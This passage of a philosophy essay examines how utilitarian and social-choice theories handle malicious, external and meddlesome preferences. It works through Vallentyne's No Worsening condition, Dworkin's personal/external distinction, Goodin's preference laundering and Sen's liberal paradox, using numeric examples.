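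Hare can answer that we should apply the arithmetic to rules rather than single events. Suppose that organisers hold ten spectacles a year, expecting each to do more good than harm. Nine draw crowds of 50 and produce a net loss of 50 each, while the tenth draws 300 and produces a net gain of 200. A ban prevents losses of 450 and forgoes a gain of 200, so critical thinking favours the ban, and people should obey it even on the day of the large crowd. This is a serious argument, because organisers are bad judges of their own shows. But if television brings each of the ten spectacles an audience of 300, they produce a total gain of 2,000, and critical thinking favours allowing them unless the side effects are large enough. A rule that allows only televised spectacles would also be simple and easy to learn.

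People who object to the utilitarian treatment of the square may be making either of two complaints. One is that the total gives the wrong verdict if the audience is large enough. The other is that the tormentors' enjoyment is counted at all, which applies even when the verdict is right. With 50 spectators the sum is −50, which gives the right verdict, but the man could still protest that his tormentors' enjoyment has offset half of his suffering in the total.

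His protest matters in practice, because a pleasure too small to decide the matter alone can do so when added to other benefits. Suppose the event would also bring the town's hotels 60 units of ordinary benefit. Neither the hotels' gain nor the enjoyment of 50 spectators would be enough on its own to justify humiliating him, but together they come to 110 units, which is enough.

Favourable facts can meet the complaint about totals, but not the other complaint. Smart and Hare had reason to think that the facts usually are favourable. Smart would have rejected the other complaint, since he thought the spectators' pleasure was as good in itself as any other. Hare could say that a decent person gives such pleasure no weight in everyday life, which is much closer to what the man wants. But Hare has to justify this rule at the critical level, where the pleasure of everyone who would have enjoyed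 breaking it counts against it.

### Vallentyne's middle position

Most writers before Peter Vallentyne either counted all welfare in full, as Smart did, or ignored the suspect part, as Harsanyi did. In *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare* (1991), Vallentyne looked for a position between these two. He calls welfare unauthorised if it comes from a source that is suspect under a given moral theory, such as malice, envy or racism. A person's full welfare includes unauthorised welfare, while reconstructed welfare is what remains after it is removed from the person's utilities.

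In the first example, Robert must play either disco or opera for Maria. She likes disco and gets nothing from opera. He likes both equally, but he enjoys making her listen to music she doesn't like.

| Option | Robert, reconstructed | Maria, reconstructed | Total | Robert, full | Maria, full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disco | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Opera | 60 | 0 | 60 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

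A utilitarian who counts all welfare must permit Robert to play opera, because the totals tie. If Robert got one more unit of enjoyment from Maria's displeasure, the utilitarian would have to require him to play it. Vallentyne thinks Maria should not lose her 60 units merely because Robert has suspect tastes.

Harsanyi would agree so far. The second example changes only Maria's full welfare. She still gets no pleasure from hearing opera, but she now strongly wants Robert to listen to it, and satisfying that wish is worth more to her than the disco. Vallentyne stipulates that this wish is unauthorised too.

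| Option | Robert, reconstructed | Maria, reconstructed | Total | Robert, full | Maria, full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disco | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Opera | 60 | 0 | 60 | 120 | 70 | 190 |

If we ignore unauthorised welfare, Robert must play disco. But both people are better off with opera, one by 60 units and the other by 10, and nobody else is affected. Ignoring suspect welfare therefore breaks the Pareto condition as applied to everything people want, just as it did with the two gardens. Vallentyne thinks opera is plainly the right choice, since no one would have grounds for complaint.

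His main condition, No Worsening, prevents a loss like Maria's in the first example. We first find the options that the theory would permit if it were applied only to reconstructed welfare. We then reject any option that gives someone less full welfare than each of those options would. In the first example, reconstructed welfare permits only disco. Opera would leave Maria with 0 instead of 60, so No Worsening rules it out. In the second, opera leaves neither of them worse off than disco does, so it remains. His other conditions together require us to choose among the remaining options by full welfare, so a utilitarian picks opera, with a total of 190.

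The order of the two stages matters. Vallentyne adds a third option to the second example, jazz, which would give Robert 50 and Maria 150 because Maria wants even more strongly for him to listen to jazz. Its total of 200 is the highest, but Robert would have had 60 with disco, so the first stage eliminates jazz and opera still wins.

On the reconstructed figures, we should leave the man in the square alone. Humiliating him would lower his full welfare by 100 units, and No Worsening forbids that whether there are a hundred spectators or a million. Vallentyne concedes that such a strict limit looks less attractive when very many people would gain a lot and one person would lose a little. He replies that it looks better once we picture the envy or racism behind those gains, and that the gainers can almost always compensate the loser. But suppose 200 spectators could each give up 0.6 units to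 raise the man's welfare by 120 in compensation. He would end up 20 units ahead and each of them 0.4 ahead. Oddly, Vallentyne's conditions would then require the spectacle, unless some other permitted arrangement had a higher total.

The complaint about what goes into the total still partly applies. Malicious enjoyment can no longer offset anybody's loss, but it still counts in choosing between options that pass the first stage. For example, the agency must flood either Y's field or Z's, the losses are equal, and X would enjoy Y's loss. Reconstructed welfare permits both options, so X's enjoyment makes it obligatory to flood Y's field. Vallentyne counts such enjoyment because he thinks it is wrong to deny somebody a benefit that takes nothing from others. In a note, he reports Will Kymlicka's objection that a person may have no claim to a benefit, as when he would like to borrow your car.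 Vallentyne accepts this in many cases, but not when the benefit takes nothing from others. In the flooding case, X's benefit does not add to the total loss, but it determines whose field is flooded.

Another difficulty is that No Worsening gives less protection to people whose own preferences are suspect, because it measures losses in full welfare. In an appendix, Vallentyne lets Robert, Maria and Sue divide money in one of three ways: $60 each; $60, $40 and $30; or $40, $40 and $70. Each of them cares only about how far he or she is ahead of the poorest, while the theory authorises only an interest in one's own money. Reconstructed welfare favours the equal division. But nobody is ahead in that division, so everyone's full welfare is zero and no other division can lower it. The conditions then select $60, $40 and $30, where Robert is $30 ahead and Maria $10. Sue gets half of what she would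 have had under the equal division, but No Worsening doesn't count this as a loss because her full welfare is still zero.

In this case, Vallentyne's conditions switch to $40, $40 and $70 if the equal division becomes unavailable, because Sue then has a lead of 30 to lose. Removing an option that the conditions did not select therefore changes what they select. He defends this by arguing that a limit on the sacrifices we may demand of someone should depend on the alternatives. He doubts that his conditions are exactly right and offers them as first approximations.

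All of this assumes a standard of authorisation, which Vallentyne leaves each moral theory to supply. The standard might authorise only preferences about oneself, or replace people's utilities with a measure of their money. It might also limit how much people may care. In one of his examples, Maria is a maniac about music, and hearing Bach rather than Mozart is worth 100 units to her when it "should" be worth 10. He does not say where the 10 comes from, and notes that without a standard for intensity there would be no such thing as caring too much. The conditions protect whatever the standard authorises. Suppose a theory authorised Robert's pleasure in Maria's displeasure but not her taste for disco. In the first example, Robert's reconstructed welfare would then be 60 for disco and 120 for opera, and Maria's would be zero for both. Because disco would leave Robert worse off, No Worsening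 would forbid him to play it for her.

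## Preferences about one's own life and preferences about others

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had already proposed a standard that Vallentyne's conditions could use. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he called a preference personal if it is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external if it is for their assignment to other people. He argued that a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences.

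This test is more general than Harsanyi's list of antisocial motives and depends only on what a preference is about. It excludes the spectators' wish to see the man in the square suffer but keeps the man's wish not to suffer, because that concerns his own life. It also excludes X's wish for deference, which Harsanyi's argument from goodwill gave no clear reason to exclude.

*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) quotes Dworkin's example of a state law school that refuses black applicants. A white candidate may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. External preferences can also be moral, like the wish to ban contraception, or friendly. For example, a white man may be happy when black people do well and even happier when white people do. Dworkin would ignore that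 preference too.

The line between personal and external preferences is unclear. Chang points out that Dworkin never specified what counts as a "good". If the pleasure of watching someone suffer is a good, then a spectator who wants that pleasure for himself has a personal preference. A preference isn't external just because it involves other people, since anyone who wants a haircut wants another person to do something. It seems to be external if the person who holds it cares how someone else's life goes, apart from any use it is to him. We could test this by asking whether spectators would be just as happy watching an actor they knew was only pretending to be humiliated. If not, their preference would count as external. But this test would misclassify some people, such as a motorcycle racing fan who wants the danger to be real but wishes the riders well.

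### How other people's feelings change a person's weight

Dworkin thought utilitarianism appeals to us mainly because it treats everyone's wishes equally. If external preferences count, a person's chance of getting what he wants depends partly on how much other people like or respect him. A policy can then increase total preference satisfaction without treating the people it harms as equals.

A little algebra shows how this happens. Let s_i be the self-regarding welfare of person i, and let c_ij be i's concern for person j. A concern of 0.2 means that i would give up 0.2 of a unit of his own welfare to give j one more unit. A negative number means that i dislikes j. Then

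u_i = s_i + (the sum, over every other person j, of c_ij·s_j).

If we add up everyone's utilities with equal weights and collect the terms, the welfare of each person j has the weight

1 + (the sum of c_ij over every other person i).

Suppose twenty neighbours dislike a man, each with a concern of −0.06. His weight in the total is then 1 − 20 × 0.06 = −0.2. If he loses 10 units, each neighbour gains 0.6, so together they gain 12 and the total rises by 2. None of them hates him much, since each would give up only 0.6 of a unit to see him lose 10.

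Affection, by contrast, adds weight to a person's preferences. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin imagines a constitution that everybody would reject, under which the preferences of a woman called Sarah count twice as much as anyone else's. He then imagines a neutral constitution in a community where many people love Sarah and want her preferences to count double. If their wish counts, she gets much of what the rejected constitution would have given her. In the formula, five friends with a concern of 0.2 each give her a weight of 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. A medicine that would bring Sarah 10 units and a friendless stranger 15 goes to Sarah, because her 10 units count as 20.

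In 1977 Dworkin called this a form of double counting. Sarah's welfare does enter the sum twice, once through her own utility and once through her friends'. But that doesn't by itself change how we rank options. If everybody had the same positive concern c for everybody else, each of n people would have the weight 1 + (n − 1)·c, and the ranking would be the same as if nobody cared about anyone else. Regan (1978), in *Glosses on Dworkin*, makes the similar point about rights that if all of everyone's preferences get extra weight, then in effect none does.

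Unequal concern causes the distortion. Suppose Ann cares about Ben's welfare half as much as her own, and Ben doesn't care about hers. When their preferences are added together, Ben's welfare gets a weight of 1.5 and Ann's gets a weight of 1. If they are equally hungry and one must go without dinner, the total is higher if Ann does, only because she is kinder.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that the sum counts nobody's preferences twice. The friends' wish for Sarah's success is their own, so discarding it undercounts them. Dworkin replied that this objection would be fair if preferences were votes, because a man who gives Sarah his vote has none left for himself, and discarding it would leave him uncounted. But somebody who reports an extra preference to a utilitarian loses no weight on his other preferences, so he has more influence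 on the total than a person who cares only about himself.

Whether Dworkin's reply works depends on the common unit. Suppose each person's own welfare can vary by one unit, independently of other people's. If we then rescale everyone's utilities so that each person's best and worst outcomes are also one unit apart, the weights change.

| Person | Concern counted | Concern counted, utilities rescaled | Concern removed |
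|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 2 | 1.83 | 1 |
| Each of her five friends | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| The disliked man | −0.2 | −0.13 | 1 |
| Each of his twenty neighbours | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |

After rescaling, Sarah and her friends have six units of weight between them, one for each person. The friends have given her some of their own influence, much as a voter might, and that makes Hart's complaint a good one here. But the disliked man's weight is still negative, so rescaling removes the double counting without fixing what was wrong with the result.

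Chang thinks the phrase "double counting" begs the question, because counting external preferences looks like counting twice only if we have already decided not to count them. By 1981 Dworkin said he had meant the phrase only to summarise his argument. The real disagreement is about what we should treat equally. Harsanyi's symmetry axiom gives equal weight to people's utilities, whatever those utilities are about, while Dworkin wanted equal weight for people's own lives. When people care more about some people than about others, a sum of utilities can't guarantee both kinds of equality.

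### The Nazi's preference

Dworkin argued in 1981 for excluding external preferences because counting them contradicts utilitarianism itself. A neutral utilitarian holds that nobody is entitled to have his preferences satisfied ahead of anyone else's unless more people share them or they are stronger. Suppose a Nazi wants Jews to get less of what they want because they are Jews. His preference expresses a theory of justice, and if utilitarianism is true, that theory is false and officials have a duty to defeat it. If they count his preference like any other, they also have a duty to try to satisfy it. Dworkin thought they could not consistently accept both duties. A taste for push-pin, a children's game, does not create this conflict, because it implies nothing about what anyone is entitled to.

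A utilitarian can reply that they count the fact that the Nazi has this preference and need not agree with it. Dworkin denied that a full theory of justice could use this distinction. He accepted only that utilitarianism as a modest procedure, for choosing a constitution among people who disagree about justice, could count the Nazi's preference without contradiction.

The charge of contradiction seems too strong. Chang sees nothing illogical in counting a preference while trying to talk its owner out of it. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) adds that if the Nazi won in this way, his policy would be justified on utilitarian grounds, which would undermine his own claim about why it was right. Chang's milder and more convincing complaint is that a utilitarian who counts political preferences carries out views he believes are false because they are popular, at the expense of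 people who don't share them.

The argument from contradiction also covers the wrong preferences. Chang notes that it would exclude every preference based on a non-utilitarian theory, including Rawls's egalitarian one. Yet it does not obviously apply to people who simply love Sarah and have no theory about what she deserves. Dworkin said that their preferences still "invade the space" of utilitarianism, but affection isn't a claim that could contradict anything. Chang instead excludes partial affection because an observer committed to equal concern for everybody would not let partiality influence the result. This is the argument about unequal weights, which does not depend on a contradiction.

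Hart also objected that a minority that loses a utilitarian calculation learns only that it is too small to outweigh the majority, not that anyone thinks it inferior. Dworkin agreed about cases in which the majority is protecting its own interests, such as its safety. But he argued that if a ban on homosexual relationships increases total utility only because the majority finds them disgusting, the minority loses because of what others think of its way of life.

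Hart also suggested that the support of disinterested liberals had been decisive in 1967, when England repealed its laws against homosexual relationships, and he asked how counting their preferences could have denied anybody equal treatment. Dworkin answered that the liberals had appealed to justice, not to their own numbers. Citizens may vote for foreign aid or welfare programmes out of a sense of justice, but the number of people who want a policy is not part of the case that it is just. He thought that the case for repeal would have been as strong if hardly any heterosexuals had wanted it, and that repeal would probably have lost if the number and intensity of preferences had decided the matter. A utilitarian who adopts Dworkin's filter can agree with all of this. The men whom the law threatened with prison had strong personal preferences for repeal, and little counted against it once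 we exclude moral disapproval.

### Harsanyi's later rule and Ng's alternative

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi treated ordinary altruism as part of people's personal preferences, and remarked that most people care more about their family and friends than about strangers. Chang reports that he later endorsed, in his 1988 essay, Dworkin's claim that the nature of utilitarian ethics suggests excluding all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

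His argument from goodwill can't support this. Goodwill towards a mother surely gives us some reason to help her child for her sake, so if a preference counts whenever goodwill obliges us to help satisfy it, hers should count. To exclude her love along with X's malice, Harsanyi has to rely on the equal treatment of persons instead. Riley (2008), in *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, doubts that utilitarians can consistently exclude external preferences at all, since they regard all satisfactions as alike in quality. A utilitarian could answer that he ignores the mother's concern because counting it would change the weight given to her child's welfare, not because it is an inferior kind of satisfaction.

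The economist Yew-Kwang Ng solved the problem by adding up welfare, by which he means happiness, instead of preferences. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, describes his own preferences with a formula much like the one above, as his own welfare plus a fraction of everybody else's. The fraction is more than zero because he is not perfectly selfish, and less than one because he is not perfectly moral. The social total already includes everyone else's welfare in full, so he would not want his partial concern for them added on top. In one of his examples, a man who could expect a fairly happy life after his country's defeat volunteers for a mission that will certainly kill him, so his choice doesn't show what is best for his own welfare.

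In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999), Ng later distinguished two forms of concern for others. If seeing other people happy makes me happy, that is a "minding effect", which counts because it is part of my own happiness. If I want them to do well beyond any happiness this brings me, that is a "concerning effect", which doesn't count because including it would involve multiple counting.

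Hostility can be divided in the same way. If the twenty neighbours feel all of their hostility as pleasure in the disliked man's losses, Ng's total includes all of it, and the man's weight remains −0.2. If they feel only half of it as pleasure, his weight rises to 0.4. Chang retells a case by Bernard Williams in which a prejudiced majority finds even the knowledge of a minority's presence "very disagreeable". That discomfort is unhappiness, so Ng's proposal would count it. The proposal removes the multiple counting but keeps the spectators' enjoyment in the total. It also abandons Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, since the volunteer's considered choice no longer determines what is good for him. Ng would still rely on people's preferences in most practical decisions, because attempts to correct them could do more harm.

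### Goodin's case for laundering preferences

Ballots do not separate the personal part of a voter's preference from the external part, so Dworkin's practical remedy was a set of rights. Under his right of political independence, nobody may receive less because others think he should, or because they care less for him than for other people. A similar right of moral independence protects people whose way of life the majority finds degrading.

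In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), Goodin describes such rights as output filters, because they block certain decisions regardless of the total. He prefers input filters, which keep certain preferences out of the total, and calls this laundering preferences. He argues that a state that weighs people's wish to degrade a man has already disrespected him, even if a right then stops it from acting on the result. This argument supports the man in the square, who protests when the enjoyment of fifty spectators offsets half of his suffering.

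Goodin hoped to justify the laundering by what people themselves prefer, and gave five grounds for it.

- People's choices may misrepresent what they want.
- They may agree to give up their designs on one another.
- They may wish they had different preferences.
- Some of their preferences may imply others that they don't acknowledge.
- The reasons for adding up preferences at all may limit which ones we can add.

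The calm spectator has made no mistake and doesn't want to lose his taste. A mutual agreement wouldn't help either, because the man in the square has no hostile preferences to give up in return. Even the two feuding neighbours would refuse such an agreement, since each had a net gain of 1 unit when both gardens were wrecked. Goodin concedes that the majority will never need anything in exchange from some permanent minorities. His last ground, the reasons for adding up preferences, rests on Harsanyi's appeal to human sympathy.

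That leaves unacknowledged preferences, for which Goodin offers an ingenious argument about sadism. He borrows from Jon Elster's account of Hegel, in which a master can't enjoy being recognised by a slave whom he treats as a thing. Similarly, a sadist finds it more satisfying to kick a man than a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity. His taste for humiliating people therefore implies a preference that public policy should respect human dignity, and the state serves this deeper preference when it ignores his demands. But the crowd in the square needs only a general respect for dignity to enjoy humiliating someone, and a society could maintain that respect while making an exception for one man. A sadist who just wants to cause pain may not care about dignity at all. Goodin admits that "principled malevolence" would get past the filtering people do for themselves, and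 says we may ultimately have to rely on ideals that don't come from anybody's preferences.

He also observes that people launder their own preferences when they make decisions together. Anthropologists studying village meetings in Thailand found that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and that the good of the community became more important to them during the discussion. In such meetings, people tend to leave out their private interests and express their views about what everyone should have. Dworkin's filter would keep the private interests and remove those views, so even fair and thoughtful votes don't supply the information that his version of utilitarianism needs.

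### A parent, a donor, a victim of theft and a house buyer

Suppose two children need the last dose of a medicine. One has two parents, each with a concern of 1 for her, so her weight is 3. The other is an orphan with a weight of 1. If we count every preference, the dose goes to the child with parents even if it would do her 10 units of good and the orphan 20. If we exclude external preferences, it goes to the orphan, which seems right for a hospital.

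Parents' love is surely still part of the case for letting them take time off work when a child is ill. We could count only their own distress, as Ng suggests. But if half of each parent's concern is distress, the loved child's weight is 2, and her 10 units tie with the orphan's 20. The parents' distress seems to matter when we decide who gets leave from work, and to matter much less when we decide who gets the last dose. The distinction between preferences about oneself and preferences about others can't explain this difference, because the parents' preference is the same in both cases.

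Suppose a woman gives money to famine relief. The gift lowers her personal welfare by 5 units and raises the recipients' by 50, so the total rises by 45 even if we ignore her generosity. But suppose the charity is wasteful and the recipients gain only 4, and she knows this and wants to give anyway. If only personal preferences count, her gift lowers the total by 1, so an official who could easily prevent it would have a reason to do so.

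Dworkin seems committed to this conclusion, since he wrote that a preference for having less so that others may have more should not count. Chang objects that officials could then "correct" the habits of ascetics, or of environmentalists who spend their spare time recycling. Chang would count the moral views people apply to their own lives and ignore only those they would impose on others. This seems a clear improvement, because the donor is deciding what to do with her own money.

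Public aid is a harder case for removing external preferences. Suppose a government adds up only its own citizens' preferences. A starving foreigner then has weight only through citizens who care about him. If a thousand of them each have a concern of 0.001 for him, his weight is 1, the same as that of a citizen whom nobody else loves or hates. If we remove external preferences, his weight drops to zero. The same would happen to future generations and, if the sum covers only human beings, to animals. A utilitarian will reply that the foreigner should have been in the sum from the start. He may well be right, but he can't show this by adding up what the citizens want for themselves. We need to know who belongs to the community before we remove external preferences.

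A wish to see thieves go to prison is partly personal, because people want to be safe and to get their belongings back. The wish that a thief should suffer for what he did is external. Leaving out external preferences has the clear advantage that a thief's popularity no longer affects whether he goes to prison. Suppose two thieves commit the same crime, each would lose 10 units by going to prison, and jailing either would benefit everybody else by 15 through deterrence. If one is as popular as Sarah and the other is as unpopular as the man with twenty hostile neighbours, the first goes free because his loss counts as 20, while the second goes to prison because his loss counts as a gain of 2. Without external preferences, both go to prison, since each loss counts as 10 and the benefit to others is 15.

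But the filter treats the victim's wish to see the thief in prison the same as a wish to see an innocent man there. Many people would say the victim's wish has a claim the other lacks, because the thief wronged him. Dworkin could accept this claim but argue that it belongs in an argument about what justice requires, where the number of indignant people is irrelevant. If so, we need an account of rights and wrongs to recognise the claim.

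The hardest case for the filter is a man who will buy a house only in a segregated street. He wants the house for himself, so his preference is personal in form, but he has it only because he despises the people the street excludes. Dworkin recognised the problem in 1977. Riley quotes his remark that personal and external elements are sometimes "inextricably tied together", so that the personal preferences we count are themselves "saturated" with prejudice. According to Riley, Harsanyi answered in 1992 that a rational utilitarianism can refuse to count choices with morally impermissible content, including those that show undue bias for or against other people's interests. This excludes the buyer's preference. But most people don't think parents' bias towards their own children is undue, so Harsanyi needs a standard for deciding which biases are.

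The difficulty remains under Chang's amendment. He would count a wish not to encounter pornography in public if the wish concerns the sexual experience people want for themselves, but the house buyer could say that he, too, only wants to choose what he encounters when he leaves his front door.

Dworkin thought such motives are often impossible to separate, because we lack the concepts to tell where taste ends and moral disapproval begins. In his 1981 article he therefore allowed a restriction based on mixed motives if it does no serious damage to the people it restricts. Confining pornography shops to one district passes this test if customers have to travel no further than people shopping for stereo equipment or diamonds. Keeping families out of a street because of their race presumably fails it. This test seems to give the right answer in both cases, but it depends on how much the restricted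 people lose and how important that loss is, not on what the preference is about.

### Wanting what belongs to somebody else

In these cases the filter removes too much, or doesn't determine what to remove. It also leaves in some preferences that ought to worry us. Imagine a second buyer who despises nobody but wants a house in the segregated street because he expects prejudiced buyers to keep its price high. His preference is purely personal, as is that of the law school candidate who favours excluding black applicants only because he would face less competition. Neither man cares about the people whose exclusion benefits him, so the filter counts both preferences in full.

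The crowd that wanted to divide the man's savings doesn't care about him at all, so every c in the formula is zero and everybody's weight is exactly 1, but taking his money still raises the total. Equal weights keep him from losing out because he is unpopular, but not because he has something that many people could use.

The crowd would be just as happy if the money came from somewhere else, so we can't call their wish external on the grounds that they want him to have less. A man who wants to keep his own wages and a man who wants his neighbour's both want money for their own enjoyment, and may want it equally strongly. We can distinguish their claims only if we know whose money it is, or what a fair share for each would be.

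## Preferences about other people's private choices and Sen's liberal paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that a society that follows everyone's unanimous preferences can't always let each person decide even what he reads, though that choice seems more obviously his own than money does. The proof uses only rankings and doesn't add up utilities, so the problem doesn't depend on a common unit or on one side outnumbering the other.

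### The theorem and the book

Sen set three conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a social ranking without cycles, so that society never prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

1. Unrestricted preferences: the rule must work for any consistent rankings that people might have.
2. The Pareto condition, in a weak form: if everyone prefers x to y, so does society.
3. Minimal liberalism: at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of options, which means that society ranks the pair as that person does.

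The third condition is meant for pairs that differ only in somebody's private affairs. It is weak, since it requires only that two people each be decisive over one such pair. Even so, no rule meets all three conditions. Suppose Ann is decisive between x and y, and Ben between z and w. Ann might rank the four options w, x, y, z, and Ben might rank them y, z, w, x. Society must then prefer x to y because Ann does, y to z because both do, z to w because Ben does, and w to x because both do. These preferences form a cycle, so every option loses to another.

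Three options are enough if the two pairs share one, as in Sen's example. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it (a), Lewd reads it (b) or nobody does (c). Prude ranks the options c, a, b from best to worst. He would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd ranks them a, b, c. He would like to read it, but would like it even more if Prude did.

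| Pair | What settles it | Social ranking |
|---|---|---|
| a and c | Prude's say over his own reading | c over a |
| b and c | Lewd's say over his own reading | b over c |
| a and b | Unanimity | a over b |

Whichever option society chooses, it prefers another. An early critic, D. K. Osborne, thought this was impossible because the Pareto condition applies only when people agree and the liberal condition only when they disagree. As Chang reports, Sen answered that the two conditions need not conflict over any single pair of options. The contradiction appears when we combine the three pairs.

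Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, explain where the cycle comes from. Minimal liberalism makes the rule ignore Lewd's preference between a and c, and Prude's between b and c. The remaining information is the same as if both people preferred a to b, b to c and c to a. Because the rule can't distinguish these cyclic preferences from Prude's and Lewd's consistent ones, it produces the ranking that would suit the cyclic preferences.

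Harsanyi's sum never cycles and always satisfies the Pareto condition, so by Sen's theorem it can't guarantee both people a say over their own reading. Suppose that on a common scale Prude's utilities are 1 for c, 0.6 for a and 0 for b, while Lewd's are 1 for a, 0.6 for b and 0 for c. The totals are 1.6 for a, 1 for c and 0.6 for b. The sum therefore ranks a highest, so only Prude should read the book, even though he doesn't want to read it and Lewd does.

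Excluding malicious preferences might prevent the cycle, since Lewd enjoys the thought of Prude's discomfort. But Lewd can have the same ranking because he sincerely believes the book would do Prude good, in which case the cycle can remain.

### Waiving a right

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people be allowed to waive their rights. Prude and Lewd could then sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Both prefer this to b, the outcome if each exercised his right. According to Chang, Gibbard argued that a libertarian who forbade the contract would be too paternalistic. The political theorist Brian Barry argued similarly that a person's right to decide a private matter protects him from unwanted interference, but he may still trade that right.

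Sen objected that on this proposal rights always give way when they conflict with unanimity. Chang replied that they give way only to something the right-holder himself wants more. This seems correct as long as he waives the right freely. Sen also pointed out that Lewd can't make sure Prude reads the book. That may be a good reason not to sign, but it doesn't show that *a* would be a worse outcome than *b*.

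Sen also objected, more subtly, that Lewd might have liberal convictions and refuse to sign, even though he would be happier if Prude read the book. If we define preferences by what people would choose, Lewd's refusal means that a is no longer unanimously preferred, and the conflict disappears. If we define the Pareto condition by people's happiness or desires, as Sen preferred, the conflict remains. Chang finds this version of the condition much less compelling, because it would still count a benefit that the person has considered and turned down.

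The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell went further, arguing from conflicts of this kind that we should give principles of fairness no weight at all, because any such principle will sometimes make everyone worse off. Waivable rights are a good answer to them, because a right that its holder can waive never blocks what everybody wants but still matters whenever people disagree. The man in the square does not waive his right, so the crowd can't humiliate him. The two feuding neighbours could waive theirs and wreck both gardens by agreement, which would count as a loss if we excluded malicious preferences, as Harsanyi does.

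But nobody can waive a right he doesn't have. The contract assumes that Prude's reading is Prude's to give up, and Lewd's is Lewd's.

### Blau's meddlers and Sen's restraint

Another approach is to look for something wrong with the two rankings. In the sense associated with Blau's (1975) *Liberal Values and Independence*, a preference is meddlesome if someone opposes what another person wants in that person's own affairs, and cares more about this than about his own. Rankings alone can sometimes show which of a person's preferences is stronger. If one pair of options lies between another pair in his ranking, his preference over the outer pair is stronger. This compares two preferences of the same person, so it doesn't need a common unit for comparing different people's preferences.

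Prude ranks the outcomes c, a, b. He prefers c to a, which differ only in whether he reads the book, and c to b, which differ only in whether Lewd reads it. Because a lies between c and b in his ranking, he cares more about keeping the book from Lewd than about not reading it himself, so his preference is meddlesome. Lewd ranks the outcomes a, b, c. He prefers b to c, which concerns his own reading, and a to c, which concerns Prude's. Because b lies between a and c, he cares more about Prude reading the book than about reading it himself, so his preference is meddlesome too.

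Given that Prude doesn't want to read the book and Lewd does, the cycle arises only if both prefer a to b. Prude must then rank the options c, a, b and Lewd must rank them a, b, c, so both fail the test. If Prude were a little less meddlesome and ranked them c, b, a, he would rather let Lewd have the book than read it himself. He and Lewd would then disagree about a and b, and society could rank the options b, c, a without contradiction, even though Lewd would still be meddlesome.

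We can use the test to identify meddlers, but we must still decide what to do about them. We could exclude external preferences, which here are what each man wants for the other. That leaves Prude's preference not to read the book and Lewd's preference to read it, and b satisfies both. We could instead deny meddlers a say over their own affairs, but that seems a harsh penalty for an opinion, and Prude might then have to read the book.

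Sen's own solution, published in 1976, relies on people restraining themselves. In the simplest case, which Chang describes, somebody who respects other people's rights prefers b to a and wants that preference to count, so a lacks unanimous support. Sen also argued that a person may have a preference without wanting it to count. Lewd can still prefer a to b but decide that this is no reason for society to make Prude read. If Lewd's preference isn't counted, only Prude's preference for a over b remains, so a no longer has unanimous support. Society can then rank the options b, c, a, as each man's right to decide about his own reading requires. Prude could set aside his preference instead, since only one of them needs to do so.

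This filter respects preference autonomy better than Harsanyi's, because the person whose preference goes uncounted has chosen to leave it out. It also explains how somebody can disapprove of a neighbour's reading and still not want the disapproval to influence the law. But it works only if someone is willing to leave a preference out. If Prude and Lewd both want all their preferences to count, the cycle returns, and the calm spectator in the square would likewise insist that his enjoyment be counted. Sen suggested that an outsider might also decide that some parts of people's preferences shouldn't count. That would deal with people who won't leave any out themselves, but the outsider would need a standard for choosing which parts to exclude.

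### Smoke in a shared room

Blau's test resembles the criterion that Harsanyi could not find in Nelson because it uses only rankings, but we can apply it only if we already know which choices belong to whom. For example, we assumed that the choice between b and c belonged to Lewd because it concerned what Lewd would read.

Vera and Sam share a room with one armchair. Vera normally sits in it, and Sam would like to smoke. There are three possible outcomes: Vera gives Sam the armchair and nobody smokes (a), Vera keeps it and Sam smokes (b), or Vera keeps it and nobody smokes (c). Vera ranks these c, a, b, because she would rather give up the chair than breathe smoke. Sam wants the chair most and a cigarette next, so he ranks them a, b, c. Their rankings are the same as Prude's and Lewd's.

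| | Smoking is Sam's business | Smoke in the room is Vera's business |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides between a and c | Vera | Vera |
| Who decides between b and c | Sam | Vera |
| Vera's preference for c over b | Meddlesome | About her own affairs |
| Social ranking | A cycle | c, a, b |

If smoking is the smoker's business, Vera is a meddler for the same reason as Prude, since she cares more about what Sam does than about where she sits. But if the air in a shared room is the business of whoever doesn't want smoke in it, both preferences that made her look like a meddler are about her own affairs, though neither her preferences nor Sam's have changed. Sam then has no decision left among these options, so his wishes for the chair and the cigarette are both about matters that belong to Vera.

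Saari and Petron nearly reverse Blau's test. They measure the strength of a preference by how many options the person ranks between the two being compared. If one person decides for x over y while another prefers y to x with at least one option in between, they say the decision imposes a strong negative externality, meaning a serious harm to someone else. They prove that in every cycle of Sen's kind each person suffers at least one such harm, and that the cycles disappear if people may decide only when they impose no such harm on anyone. In their view, we should think less about the rights of those who decide and more about the rights of their victims.

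This rule is attractive in the shared room. Vera prefers c to b with a in between, so she strongly objects to the smoke and Sam may not smoke. But Prude also prefers c to b with a in between, so Lewd may not decide to read the book. Lewd's objection to c is equally strong, so Prude may not decide against reading it. The rule removes the cycle by denying both men the decision about their own reading. The same rankings that make both men meddlers under Blau's test make them victims under Saari and Petron's.

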